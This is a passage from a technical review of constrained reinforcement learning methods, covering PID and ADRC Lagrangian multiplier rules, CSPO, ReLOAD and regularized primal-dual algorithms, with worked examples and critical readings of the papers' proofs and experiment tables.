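With w = (1, −1) and a = (1, −1), the output equals s. With w = (−1, 1) and a = (−1, 1), the two units have swapped roles and the output is still s. If we average the two sets of weights, all four weights become zero and so does the output.

Networks from one training run rarely differ by such a swap, and averaging their weights can work when the weights are close together, because the output is then almost linear in them. Policies at opposite ends of an oscillation are usually not close. Even a perfect average of their action probabilities would not reproduce the mixture, as the lever example in the section on convergence theorems showed. The alternative is to reduce the oscillation.

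### The multiplier as an integral controller

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat training as a system to be controlled. The cost is the measured quantity, the limit is its target, and the multiplier is the control input. Apart from the stop at zero, the standard update makes the multiplier equal to its starting value plus

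K_I × (sum of all past values of C(π) − b),

where K_I is the multiplier's step size. Control engineers call this integral control, because it responds to the accumulated error.

Integral control reacts late. The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. The penalty is then at its largest even though there is no violation left, and the cost keeps falling. The agent stays needlessly cautious until the multiplier comes back down. The cost therefore runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of the multiplier, as x does relative to y in the xy problem. Stooke and colleagues found the same shift when they trained a four-legged robot to press buttons in Safety Gym.

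Their analysis builds on work by Platt and Barr from 1988, which replaces the separate updates with continuous motion. For an objective f to minimize and a constraint g(x) = 0, the parameters x then follow the equation of an oscillator:

x″ + A x′ + K_I g(x) ∇g(x) = 0.

The last term pulls x back toward the constraint. The matrix A, which equals the second derivatives of f plus m times those of g, acts as friction. Platt and Barr showed that the motion settles at a solution that satisfies the constraint if A is positive definite, which means there is friction in every direction.

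In a CMDP, this damping can be missing. Return and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so their second derivatives are zero and A = 0. This linearity, which makes the CMDP a linear program, also leaves plain gradient updates on the occupancy measure undamped. In the parameters of a neural network, A is generally not zero, but it isn't guaranteed to be positive definite.

For the xy problem, the equation reduces to x″ = −K_I x. The period is 2π/√K_I, and if the multiplier starts too low by an amount D, the cost overshoots the limit by D/√K_I. Raising K_I a hundredfold reduces both the period and the overshoot tenfold. A larger K_I also made the oscillations faster and smaller in the Safety Gym experiments.

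### Adding proportional and derivative terms

The PID rule of Stooke and colleagues adds two terms to the integral one. At each update it computes

- the current violation, Δ = C(π) − b;
- the accumulated violation, I ← max(0, I + Δ);
- the latest increase in cost, D = max(0, C(π) − previous cost);
- the multiplier, m = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

The proportional term, K_P Δ, raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and withdraws it as soon as the violation ends. The derivative term, K_D D, responds to a rising cost even below the limit. For example, with a limit of 25, K_P and K_D both at 0.1, and no accumulated violation, a jump in cost from 10 to 24 sets the multiplier to −0.1 + 1.4 = 1.3, although the policy is still safe. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it never slows a return to safety.

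The integral term is still needed because the multiplier usually has to be positive even when the violation is zero. In the two-state problem, the multiplier has to be 1. With K_P = 4 and no integral term, the system would settle where 4(v − 1/2) = 1, at v = 0.75, and the agent would permanently exceed the limit of 1/2.

In the oscillator equation, the proportional term adds K_P ∇g∇gᵀ to the friction matrix A. This addition is never negative, but it slows only motion that changes the cost. In the xy problem, if y is the running sum of hx plus K_P times the current x, the squared distance eventually changes by an average factor of 1 − hK_P + h² per step while the motion oscillates. With h = 0.1 and K_P = 0.5, this factor is 0.96, so after 1,000 steps the distance has fallen to about a billionth of its starting value. Without the proportional term, it would have grown 145-fold.

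The size of the gain matters. At K_P = h, the damping only cancels the outward drift. Essentially the same thing happens when only the multiplier uses an optimistic update (a remedy covered in the next section), and Moskovitz and colleagues find that training circles in that case. The policy must also change gradually. If it jumps to its best response in the two-state problem, it still alternates between v = 0 and v = 1, whatever formula sets the multiplier.

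The derivative term is harder to analyse. It weakens both the existing friction and the pull toward the constraint, and it adds a force that depends on how the constraint curves along the direction of motion. Stooke and colleagues warn that the term may be prone to instability.

These derivations assume continuous motion, exact gradients and a constraint that must hold with equality. They show how the new terms change the equation, but Stooke and colleagues leave to future work a rigorous analysis of the effects and of how to choose the gains. The rule also drops the RCPO theorem's assumption that the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, because the proportional term helps by changing quickly.

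### What the Safety Gym experiments measured

Stooke and colleagues added their rule to PPO and tested it on four Safety Gym tasks with the Point, Car and Doggo robots. Their implementation smooths the proportional and derivative terms to reduce noise. It also divides the combined objective by 1 + m, where m is the multiplier, so that a large multiplier does not cause a large policy step.

The main experiment varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with K_P set to 0, 0.25 or 1 and four runs per setting. It measured safety as the total strong violation over each run. When K_I was below 0.1, the proportional term reduced this total on all four tasks. Above 0.1, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

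A fast integral term could also suppress the oscillations, but on the button task with Doggo, K_I = 0.1 made the multiplier swing between its extremes from one update to the next, and the final return was lower. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the agent could keep improving its reward. In another test on the same task, the derivative term removed the initial overshoot.

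These comparisons are good evidence for the multiplier rule, because the program with K_P = 0 is the same in every other respect. Stooke and colleagues also report better results than the 2019 benchmark of Ray and colleagues, but their policy network has memory, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule. They chose the gains by hand.

The gains also depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged but makes the optimal multiplier ten times larger, and every gain has to grow with it. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Training on the point robot's goal task was then almost identical with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

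### ADRC-Lagrangian: a moving target and an observer

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the ALaM group) addresses the problem of choosing PID gains. It uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates everything unknown about a system as one combined disturbance and then cancels it.

The method first replaces the fixed limit b with a moving target r(t), which starts at the current cost and approaches b smoothly. Suppose the cost is initially 75 and not changing, the limit is 25, and the target's speed setting is 0.1, as in the main experiments. If one unit of time is one update, the target is about 62 after 10 updates, 35 after 30 and 27 after 50. The rule therefore allows violations early in training to avoid a sudden rise in the penalty.

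The second part is the observer. It uses a model in which the multiplier directly changes the acceleration of the cost:

C″ = f − m,

where f is the disturbance. The observer compares the actual change in cost with the change that the multiplier should have caused, and attributes the rest to f. Its gain ω determines how quickly the estimate adapts. The multiplier is then the sum of this estimate, k₁ times the gap between cost and target, and k₂ times the rate at which the gap changes, minus the target's acceleration.

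Substituting the observer's formula into this rule gives a PID rule applied to the gap e = C − r:

m = (k₁ + ωk₂) e + (k₂ + ω) e′ + ωk₁ ∫e − r″.

If the target stays at b and ω is constant, this is an ordinary PID rule, apart from the stops at zero. The observer therefore provides no information that a PID rule lacks. The new parts are the moving target and the adjustment of ω during training, which changes all three gains together.

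Zhang and colleagues describe PID and the standard multiplier update as special cases of their method, but this needs qualifying because the method requires k₁ and k₂ to be positive. Solving for k₁, k₂ and ω shows that a PID rule has an equivalent with positive k₁ and k₂ only if K_P × K_D is greater than K_I. The standard update doesn't meet this condition, because it has K_P = K_D = 0. The PID baseline in their experiments doesn't meet it either. It has K_P = 0.1 and K_I = K_D = 0.01, which gives an equivalent with k₂ of about −0.08.

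The same inequality determines whether a PID rule is stable in the model C″ = f − m. In this model, the baseline should therefore oscillate with growing amplitude. Either the baseline is poorly tuned or the model describes training poorly.

### What the ADRC stability result covers

The stability claim is that the cost converges to its limit if ω exceeds a threshold, which depends on how sensitive the disturbance can be to the cost and its rate of change. The result assumes that any remaining time-dependent disturbance settles to a constant. The model in the main text has a sign error that makes a larger multiplier push the cost up. An appendix corrects this and describes the model as a local abstraction of training.

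According to the appendix, the analysis also doesn't guarantee anything about individual episodes or show that the policy converges globally. The stability claim covers any real number as the cost limit, even negative limits that no policy could meet when costs are non-negative, so it concerns a system whose cost can be driven to any value. The claim doesn't involve the return, so it doesn't bound the optimality gap.

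The choice of model is also open to question. In Stooke and colleagues' gradient updates, the multiplier affects how fast the cost changes, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' model it affects the acceleration of the cost. Momentum in the optimizer could make the second model more realistic, but Zhang and colleagues do not derive it from the policy update.

A second result covers a disturbance that keeps changing, at a rate of at most L, and bounds the long-run gap between cost and target by a constant times L/ω. The appendix bounds L using the size of the trust region. With costs of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99, a KL limit of 0.02 and one unit of time per update, that bound on L is at least 16,000. The constant is at least 10 at the experiments' setting of k₁ = 0.1, so guaranteeing a gap below 1 would require ω of at least 160,000. Since ω is also part of the derivative gain, the multiplier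 would then react strongly to even slight noise in the cost.

The model also predicts oscillation at the experiments' settings (k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.01), where it has very little damping. Even with a perfect estimate of the disturbance, the gap would oscillate with a period of about 20 updates, and the amplitude would take about 139 updates to halve.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the observer's estimate of the disturbance has a smaller error than integral control at every frequency. They compare the complete estimate with its own integral part inside the same controller, not training under ADRC with training under PID. The program also has to estimate the threshold for ω from differences between noisy costs, so ω is not guaranteed to be large enough.

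### The reported reductions

The paper's headline figures are reductions of up to 74 percent in the rate of violations, 89 percent in their size and 67 percent in average cost. Many reductions were smaller, but some in the paper's tables were larger. The table gives results for PPO on four tasks with a cost limit of 25, averaged over five runs. Violations are the share of training episodes that exceeded the limit.

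| Task | Violations, standard | Violations, PID | Violations, ADRC | Cost, standard | Cost, PID | Cost, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% | 84.1 | 69.0 | 34.2 |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% | 33.5 | 31.2 | 18.9 |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% | 54.2 | 49.0 | 30.1 |
| RacecarPush | 58% | 71% | 47% | 35.5 | 49.7 | 29.4 |

ADRC had the fewest violations on every task, but its average cost over training was above the limit on three of them. PID had more violations than the standard update on two tasks, which is consistent with its gains being poorly chosen.

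An agent can violate the limit less often by staying far below it, even if its oscillations don't shrink. This seems to explain part of ADRC's improvement. On a hopping-robot task, ADRC reduced violations under TRPO from 39 percent to 1 percent, but the average cost also fell from 24.4 to 12.0 and the return from 1,448 to 1,081. On a running task, adding ADRC to RCPO lowered the final return from 2,297 to 1,642, although RCPO's final cost was already within the limit.

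The method still needs tuning. On a task where a car pushes a box, ADRC with PPO had violations in 16 percent of episodes at k₁ = 0.1 and in 86 percent at k₁ = 1, which is worse than PID (67 percent) and the standard update (46 percent).

Some of the tables conflict. On CarButton with PPO, the complete method's violation rate is 50 percent in the main results but 94 percent in the ablation study, which tests the method with parts removed. Results for three other base algorithms are listed under one task in one table and a different task in another. In the ablation study on RacecarGoal, the violation rate rose from 33 percent to 54 percent without one of the two new parts and to 65 percent without the other, compared with 79 percent for PID. Both parts appear to help on that task, but we cannot tell which matters more because two tables assign the 54 and 65 percent figures to opposite parts.

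### CSPO: an immediate correction in the policy update

Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO) leaves the standard multiplier update unchanged and adds a correction to the policy update. Let g be the current violation and ‖∇g‖ the length of its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. To first order, the shortest step that brings the policy back to the limit has length g/‖∇g‖. A violation of 10 needs a step of length 5 where the gradient has length 2, but only 0.5 where it has length 20. The method therefore uses the effective multiplier

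m + α max(0, g)/‖∇g‖²,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove.

The added term is in effect a proportional term whose gain adapts to the slope of the constraint. Unlike the PID version, it acts only when the policy exceeds the limit. It is also recalculated during the policy update, whereas the PID multiplier stays fixed until the next batch of data.

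*CSPO* proves that the correction does not change which points satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum of the constrained problem. The proof assumes little more than smooth functions. The correction and its gradient are both zero wherever the constraint holds, so the problem has the same solutions with or without the correction. The proof does not show that training reaches them.

The convergence theorem shows that an idealized version approaches a stationary point, which may be far from the best policy, within on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates. At ε = 0.1, that is a million updates, ignoring constants. The idealized version uses exact gradients and takes one policy step per multiplier step, whereas the program takes up to about 390. The theorem also requires a policy step size of order ε⁴ and a multiplier step size that does not depend on ε, so the multiplier has to adapt much faster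 than the policy, which is the opposite of the condition for RCPO. Finally, the proof applies a theorem about one fixed objective, but the weight 1/‖∇g‖² changes the objective at each update.

Another result shows that a small enough policy step reduces the violation whenever the violation exceeds roughly δ/α, where δ is the product of upper bounds on the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. Below that threshold, the reward gradient may still push the cost up. The geometric argument assumes a step size of 1, but at the program's learning rate of 0.0003, one plain gradient step would remove only 0.03 percent of the intended amount. An optimizer such as Adam changes the step again.

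### Recovery times and sensitivity to the multiplier's settings

The experiments cover nine tasks with a limit of 25 and five runs of 10 million steps each. CSPO finished within the limit on all nine. The next table shows the average number of training epochs each method needed to become safe again after a violation. Augmented PPO (APPO) also adds a quadratic penalty on violations, but does not scale the penalty by the gradient.

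| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| PointButton | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| CarGoal | 7.2 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| CarButton | 11.8 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Ant | 14.0 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Humanoid | 9.7 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.3 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Hopper | 20.7 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Swimmer | 8.7 | 12.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

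CSPO recovered faster than both PPO-Lagrangian and PID on every task, but APPO was faster still on three tasks and close behind CSPO on several others. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having an immediate penalty, and less from scaling it by the gradient. Running CSPO without the scaling would test this more directly, since APPO differs from CSPO in other ways too.

PID recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks but had more violations on seven. Both can happen because a cost that stays close to the limit crosses it often but briefly, so the number of violations can rise even as the oscillations get smaller. On two of the navigation tasks, PID's returns were about 6, compared with 22 and 28 for PPO-Lagrangian. The published table of settings does not list PID's gains. The independent tests of automatic multipliers covered in a later section are a better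 basis for ranking the rules.

CSPO should depend less on the multiplier's settings because its correction also helps enforce the constraint. The paper tests this against PPO-Lagrangian with four starting values and four learning rates for the multiplier, on one set of navigation and locomotion tasks, but reports the results only as training curves. CSPO reached similar final returns and costs with starting values from 0.001 to 0.05. With a starting value of 0.1, it remained too cautious and left part of its cost budget unused. PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive, with long violations or oscillations at small starting values and excessive caution at large ones.

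Starting the multiplier at 0.1 has a surprisingly lasting effect. Under the published update with a learning rate of 0.035, a policy whose cost is 3 below the limit lowers the multiplier by about 0.1 in one epoch, so the effect of the initial value should disappear almost at once. Either the early caution leads the policy to a different solution, or the code changes the multiplier more slowly than the formula does, as programs that use Adam for this step do. In the learning-rate tests, CSPO's results differed mainly early in training and changed little by the end, while PPO-Lagrangian showed larger cost oscillations.

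## Algorithms whose final policy provably converges

The multiplier rules in the previous section reduce oscillation, but none comes with a proof that the final policy approaches the best feasible one. Researchers have obtained such proofs by changing the gradient steps, adding terms to the Lagrangian, or solving the dual problem and then computing the policy from the multiplier. Most of these proofs are for tabular problems with exact values.

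### Optimistic gradient steps

ReLOAD replaces the current gradient g with an optimistic gradient, 2g − g₋, where g₋ is the previous gradient. This equals g + (g − g₋), so it estimates the next gradient by assuming that the last change will repeat. The method comes from research on two-player games and generative adversarial networks, where training can also circle the solution.

In the xy problem of the previous section, the optimistic steps are

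x′ = x − h(2y − y₋) and y′ = y + h(2x − x₋),

where x₋ and y₋ are the values before the latest step. Compared with a plain step, the extra movement points inward. With h = 0.1, it pulls the point in by about 1 percent of its distance at each step, while the plain step pushes it out by about 0.5 percent.

It would be convenient to change only the multiplier's update and leave the reinforcement learning algorithm as it is. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that this is not enough in general. Their counterexample is the xy problem, in which the distance grows at every step size if only one player is optimistic. The growth is slow, as the results for h = 0.1 show:

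| Players that take optimistic steps | Distance from the solution after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Neither | 145 times the starting distance |
| One | 1.05 times |
| Both | 0.006 times |

A PID rule with a large enough proportional gain converges in this problem, so the result does not rule out every method that changes only the multiplier.

In a CMDP, the optimistic method changes both the multiplier update and the policy update. The multiplier becomes max(0, m + η(2C − C₋ − b)), where C and C₋ are the current and previous costs and b is the cost limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost has just fallen from 40 to 30. The ordinary update still raises the multiplier by 5η, because the cost exceeds the limit by 5. The optimistic update lowers it, because 2 × 30 − 40 − 25 = −5. The policy update multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η(2Q − Q₋)), where Q and Q₋ are the action's current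 and previous values under the penalized reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

In the two-state problem, plain gradient steps produce growing oscillations. Optimistic gradient steps of size 0.1, starting from v = 0.6 and m = 1, bring v and m within 0.02 of the solution after 340 steps.

### What the ReLOAD proof covers

The convergence proof optimizes over the occupancy measure rather than the policy, which makes the Lagrangian linear in each player's variable. Moskovitz and colleagues extend a convergence result by Malitsky and Tam so that the two players can measure step length differently, for example with the KL divergence for probabilities and Euclidean distance for multipliers. They show that successive iterates get closer together and that the limit is a saddle point of the CMDP.

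This is consistent with the earlier finding that a fixed multiplier is not enough. The theorem covers the policy and multiplier together, so the policy approaches a best response that also leaves the multiplier unchanged.

The theorem does not give a convergence rate for CMDPs. A second theorem proves exponentially fast convergence, but only if the problem is strongly monotone, meaning that for any two points, the inner product of the difference in gradients and the difference in position is at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance. In a CMDP without regularization, the two players' contributions cancel, so this inner product is zero.

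The corollary for CMDPs also overstates the range of permitted step sizes. It allows any step size below 1/2 because the proof assumes that the gradient changes no faster than the variables. In Euclidean distance, this holds for a single constraint only if the vector of its rewards has a length of at most 1. In the two-state problem, two of the four state-action pairs earn 1, so the length is √2 and the theorem covers only step sizes below about 0.35. If 10,000 state-action pairs each have a cost of 1, the limit is 0.005.

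Each step in the theorem finds the best point among all valid occupancy measures, which requires knowing the transition probabilities. Practical algorithms update a policy instead, and the return is not a concave function of the policy. Moskovitz and colleagues list the lack of theory for this case as a shortcoming of their analysis. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) narrows the gap by proving that an optimistic policy gradient method converges in the last iterate. The error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, so tightening the target error from 0.1 to 0.01 only about doubles the number of iterations. However, the factor depends on the problem, and Lu and colleagues note in their comparison of last-iterate results that the rate relies on the coverage assumption and on constants that may be unbounded.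 The proof does not extend to neural networks.

### Why the neural version keeps an old value network

A neural program estimates the gradient from a mini-batch of sampled states. If it stores only the last gradient, the difference g − g₋ mixes the change in the policy with the change in the sample. Suppose the values have not changed, but their average is 3 in the previous batch and 5 in the current one. The optimistic estimate is then 2 × 5 − 3 = 7, although there is no change to correct for. If the noise in the two batches is independent, the optimistic gradient also has five times the variance of the ordinary one.

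ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both networks on the current batch. In the example, both networks give 5, and the optimistic estimate is also 5. The multiplier's update follows the same rule.

Most of the program's steps still differ from those in the theorem. The table describes the version built on IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects data on many machines in parallel.

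| Part | Theorem | IMPALA version of ReLOAD |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Occupancy measure | Network parameters |
| Values | Exact | Learned critics, corrected for data from older policies |
| Policy update | Exact minimum at each step | Five gradient steps |
| Step size | Constant in the corollary, below a known bound | Several rates that shrink on a schedule |
| Multiplier | Any non-negative number | Passes through a sigmoid, so the weight on the constraint lies between 0 and 1 |
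| Multiplier's optimistic step | Two successive costs | Cost estimates from networks two updates apart |

The paper's formulas contain two errors that matter for implementation. The tabular pseudocode defines the mixed value as weighted cost minus reward, but then raises the probability of actions for which this value is high. Another formula omits the factor of 2. Both are probably misprints, since the pseudocode for the IMPALA version has the right sign and includes the factor.

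### ReLOAD on problems with a known solution

Moskovitz and colleagues repeated their experiments with eight random seeds. In the two-state problem, they trained the tabular agents for 500 episodes of ten steps each. ReLOAD converged to the solution, while the same algorithm with ordinary gradients kept oscillating, and only its average converged.

They then used a policy network with 16 hidden units and trained it for 30,000 episodes. ReLOAD again came close to the saddle point, apart from some noise, while the standard method circled it. Without the trust region, ReLOAD also failed to converge. Applying optimism directly to the stored parameter gradients worked almost as well as keeping the old value network, as expected when there are only two states and batches are therefore similar. The final distance from the saddle point grew sharply with the average error of the value estimates, so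 their accuracy mattered even in this small problem.

The second test was Catch, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. An added constraint limits the time spent in the three leftmost columns. Each step there counts 0.2 toward a limit of 1, so the agent can spend about five steps there, enough for one short trip. The standard agent alternated between two behaviors. It either caught the ball but lingered on the left, or ignored balls that fell there. The ReLOAD agent waited on the right until the last moment, then went left to make the catch.

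### ReLOAD on control tasks

For larger tasks, Moskovitz and colleagues score agents by their weighted reward:

task reward − w × max(0, constrained quantity − limit).

The weight w comes from the same estimate of the optimal multiplier that the fixed-multiplier agents use. When w is small, violations lower the score only slightly, so the score alone cannot show whether an agent is safe.

ReLOAD was compared with three existing methods on three tasks from the Real-World RL suite (RWRL), which adds constraints to simulated control tasks. Each task had 12 settings. One of the existing methods kept the multiplier fixed at 0.1, another learned it by ordinary gradient steps, and the third, MetaL, also adapted the multiplier's learning rate. ReLOAD had the highest weighted reward in 20 of the 36 settings, including eight of the nine most difficult. It came first in all 12 cart-pole settings, but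 the weight on violations there was about 0.036, so a violation of 80 lowered the score by only about 3. With full weight on violations, it would have come first in seven. On the walking task, ReLOAD came first in only two settings. In the hardest walking settings, its violations ranged from 157 to 219, compared with 3 to 17 for the method that used ordinary gradient steps.

These tasks are also a weak test of the main claim, because Moskovitz and colleagues found that the suite's limits were extreme enough to prevent oscillation, the problem ReLOAD addresses. They therefore assembled the Oscillating Control Suite, a set of five tasks on which standard agents do oscillate. They used IMPALA as the base algorithm for the first two tasks in the table and DMPO, which has a distributional critic, for the other three. "Direct optimism" means optimistic steps on the stored parameter gradients. Each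 cell gives the weighted reward, followed by the violation in brackets.

| Task and constraint | Standard | PID | Fixed multiplier | Direct optimism | ReLOAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, height | 355 (6) | 408 (49) | 357 (154) | 488 (20) | 549 (39) |
| Reacher, velocity | 437 (117) | 429 (98) | 894 (178) | 22 (198) | 938 (210) |
| Walker, velocity | 196 (151) | 300 (150) | 118 (502) | 108 (154) | 321 (153) |
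| Quadruped, torque | −255 (558) | −232 (603) | −328 (359) | −220 (601) | −137 (615) |
| Humanoid, height | 93 (577) | 40 (484) | −46 (45) | 2 (587) | 114 (521) |

ReLOAD had the highest score on every task, and its training curves show much smaller swings. On the height-limited Walker task, for example, the agent learned a steady kneeling walk. ReLOAD's advantage is clear on the two IMPALA tasks, but on the other three its margin over the next best method is comparable to the standard errors. On Humanoid, it leads the standard agent by 22, with standard errors of 44 and 77.

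However, smaller swings did not make the agents safe. ReLOAD had the largest violation of all the methods on Reacher and Quadruped. On the velocity-limited Walker task, its violation was 152.9 with a standard error of 2.0 over eight runs, so all eight must have finished above the limit. The ranking also depends on the weight, which was about 0.11 on Reacher. With any weight above 0.82, ReLOAD without its trust region would have scored higher there than the complete method.

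The agents with a fixed multiplier showed both extremes that best responses tend to take. On the velocity-limited Walker task, they earned a task reward of 933 and largely ignored the limit. On Humanoid, they earned nothing. On Reacher, they scored 894, which was the second-best result in the table and more than double the standard agent's score. The PID agents used K_P = 0.95 and K_D = 0.9 from earlier work, and tuning these values for each task might have improved the results.

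The comparison with direct optimism is good evidence for keeping the old value network. Direct optimism did nearly as well as ReLOAD in the two-state problem, but on Reacher it scored 22 to ReLOAD's 938.

### Regularization and the bias it adds

Ding and colleagues also prove last-iterate convergence for a method that changes the Lagrangian and leaves the gradient steps plain. Their regularized Lagrangian is

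L(π, m) + τ(H(π) + m²/2),

where τ is a small positive weight. H(π) is the expected discounted sum of −log π(a | s), which rewards random behaviour. The policy maximizes this expression and the multiplier minimizes it, so the second term penalizes large multipliers. The regularized problem has exactly one saddle point, even if the original one has many.

In the xy problem, the corresponding terms pull both players toward zero, so each step of size h multiplies the squared distance by (1 − hτ)² + h², where τ is the regularization weight. With h = τ = 0.1, the squared distance shrinks by about 1 percent per step and the point spirals inward. With τ = 0.01, steps of 0.1 spiral outward again, because convergence requires h to be less than about 2τ. The best step size is about 0.01, which shrinks the squared distance by only 0.01 percent per step. Making the regularization weight ten times smaller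 therefore requires about a hundred times as many steps.

A smaller weight is desirable because regularization moves the solution. The multiplier's update becomes

m + η(C(π) − b − τm),

which stops changing when C(π) − b = τm. If the constraint matters, the optimal multiplier is positive, so the method converges to a policy that exceeds the limit. In the two-state problem with τ = 0.1, the regularized solution has m = 0.96 and v = 0.596, almost 0.1 over the limit of 0.5. With τ = 0.01, v is 0.51.

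The entropy term lowers the penalized return at the regularized solution by at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ) from its maximum, where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, this bound is about 1.4, compared with a largest possible return of 100.

Ding and colleagues point out that the user can offset the remaining violation with a stricter limit. If the theorem bounds the violation by ε, training with the limit b − ε keeps the final policy's cost within b. The loss in return is moderate when the Slater margin is large. If the cost of some policy π′ is ξ below the limit, the loss is at most ε(R* − R(π′))/ξ, because mixing the occupancy measure of π′ with the optimal one can meet the stricter limit. For example, the loss is at most 0.5 if ε = 0.1, ξ = 1 and the return of π′ is 5 below the optimum.

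### What the regularized proofs require

Ding and colleagues update the policy and the multiplier once per iteration, with the same constant step size for both. The theorem therefore requires neither an inner loop nor the widely separated step sizes of the RCPO theorem. The proof measures the distance to the regularized saddle point at each iteration, using the squared difference for the multiplier and, for the policy, the KL divergence in each state, weighted by how often the regularized optimal policy visits that state. The number of iterations hardly depends on the number of states and actions.

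However, the method requires the policy to give every action a probability of at least ε₀/|A|, for a chosen ε₀, because the entropy term contains log π, which is unbounded as a probability approaches zero. With four actions and ε₀ = 0.01, the minimum is 0.0025. At that probability, an agent that faces the same dangerous option at each of 100 steps would choose it at least once in 22 percent of episodes. A neural policy trained with PPO usually has no such minimum.

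Lu and colleagues list this result as limited to a single constraint. Ding and colleagues write that they use one constraint only to simplify the notation and that the algorithm and theory extend readily to several. Both descriptions may be fair, since the published theorem covers one constraint and the extension would need its own proof.

Müller and colleagues also regularize both the policy and the multiplier, but for fixed-length episodes. Montenegro and colleagues regularize only the multiplier, so the policy has no entropy term to make its best response unique. Their proof also relies on coverage and, for general policy classes, on Fisher non-degeneracy. In the xy problem, a quadratic penalty on one player is enough for convergence if its weight τ exceeds the step size h, whereas optimism in one player is not enough.

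### Solving the dual problem

Dual descent treats the multiplier as the only variable. For each multiplier, it finds the best policy for the penalized problem, then uses that policy's cost to adjust the multiplier. Without regularization, this method has the fault shown earlier in the two-state problem, where the best policy jumps between v = 1 and v = 0 as the multiplier passes 1.

An entropy bonus removes the jump. With entropy weight τ, the best response in the two-state problem is

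v = 1 / (1 + exp((m − 1)/τ)),

which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as m increases. The table repeats the earlier calculation, with the same starting multiplier of 0.5 and the same step size of 0.4, but with τ = 0.1.

| Update | Multiplier m | Best response v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.697 | 0.954 |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.771 |
| 4 | 0.987 | 0.532 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

With regularization, the policy itself converges, not just its average. A smaller τ brings the regularized problem closer to the original one but makes the best response more sensitive to the multiplier. At τ = 0.01, the policy would oscillate again with a step size of 0.4, and it converges only with step sizes below 0.08. The general theory uses much smaller step sizes. For one constraint, the step size in Lu and colleagues' first theorem is τ(1 − γ)³. At τ = 0.1, this is 0.0001 for γ = 0.9 and 10⁻⁷ for γ = 0.99.

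Ying and colleagues proved a last-iterate guarantee for dual descent in 2022 using Nesterov acceleration, which extrapolates from earlier iterates to reach the minimum sooner. Lu and colleagues removed the coverage assumption from that proof with a bound that holds in every state. Changing the multiplier by d changes the value of each action under the best response by at most d/(1 − γ), and therefore changes the logarithm of each action probability by at most 2d/(τ(1 − γ)). The dual function is therefore smooth regardless of where episodes start.

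The first version, which doesn't use acceleration, needs about 1/ε⁴ evaluations to reach an error of ε. If the multiplier's objective value is within Δ of its minimum, the policy's error is of order √(Δ/τ) + τ, so an error of ε requires τ of order ε and Δ of order ε³. Gradient descent then needs about 1/(τΔ) updates, which is 1/ε⁴. This version uses the average of all the multipliers, which is easy to store and use, unlike an average policy.

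Adding a quadratic penalty on the multiplier, with weight μ, reduces the number of updates without acceleration to about 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor. This is because each update multiplies the distance to the regularized solution by about 1 − βμ/2, where β is the multiplier's step size, and both β and μ are of order ε. The penalty also makes the effect of an inaccurate policy solution shrink at every later update, whereas in the first version all such errors count equally.

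An augmented Lagrangian instead stabilizes the multiplier by adding a penalty (ρ/2)(C(π) − b)² to the policy optimization problem. In the two-state problem with m = 0.5 and ρ = 2, the penalty changes the best response from v = 1 to v = 0.75. The update m + ρ(v − 1/2) then gives exactly 1, and the next best response is 1/2. The penalty makes the policy step harder because the square of an expected cost is not a sum of rewards over time, so the penalized problem is no longer an ordinary MDP. The augmented Lagrangian method that Lu's group published earlier in 2026 and the method of Ying and colleagues both have to solve the policy optimization problem accurately in an inner loop.

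### Replacing the inner loop with a few policy steps

Solving the policy's problem accurately takes a lot of computation. Lu and colleagues use the natural policy gradient with an entropy bonus, and each step multiplies the error by γ. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 66 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 690 at γ = 0.99, and the algorithm would have to repeat these steps for every update of the multiplier.

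Their remedy is to take only K policy steps, starting from the previous policy. This can work because a small change in the multiplier changes the best response only slightly, so the previous policy is already close to the new best response. The proof has to show that the policy always stays close to the best response as the multiplier changes.

For one constraint, let Φ measure the distance between the current policy and its target, combining the error in the action values with the error in the log-probabilities. If the multiplier moves by d, the next distance is at most

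½(1 + γ)γ^(K−1) × (Φ + 2d/(1 − γ)²).

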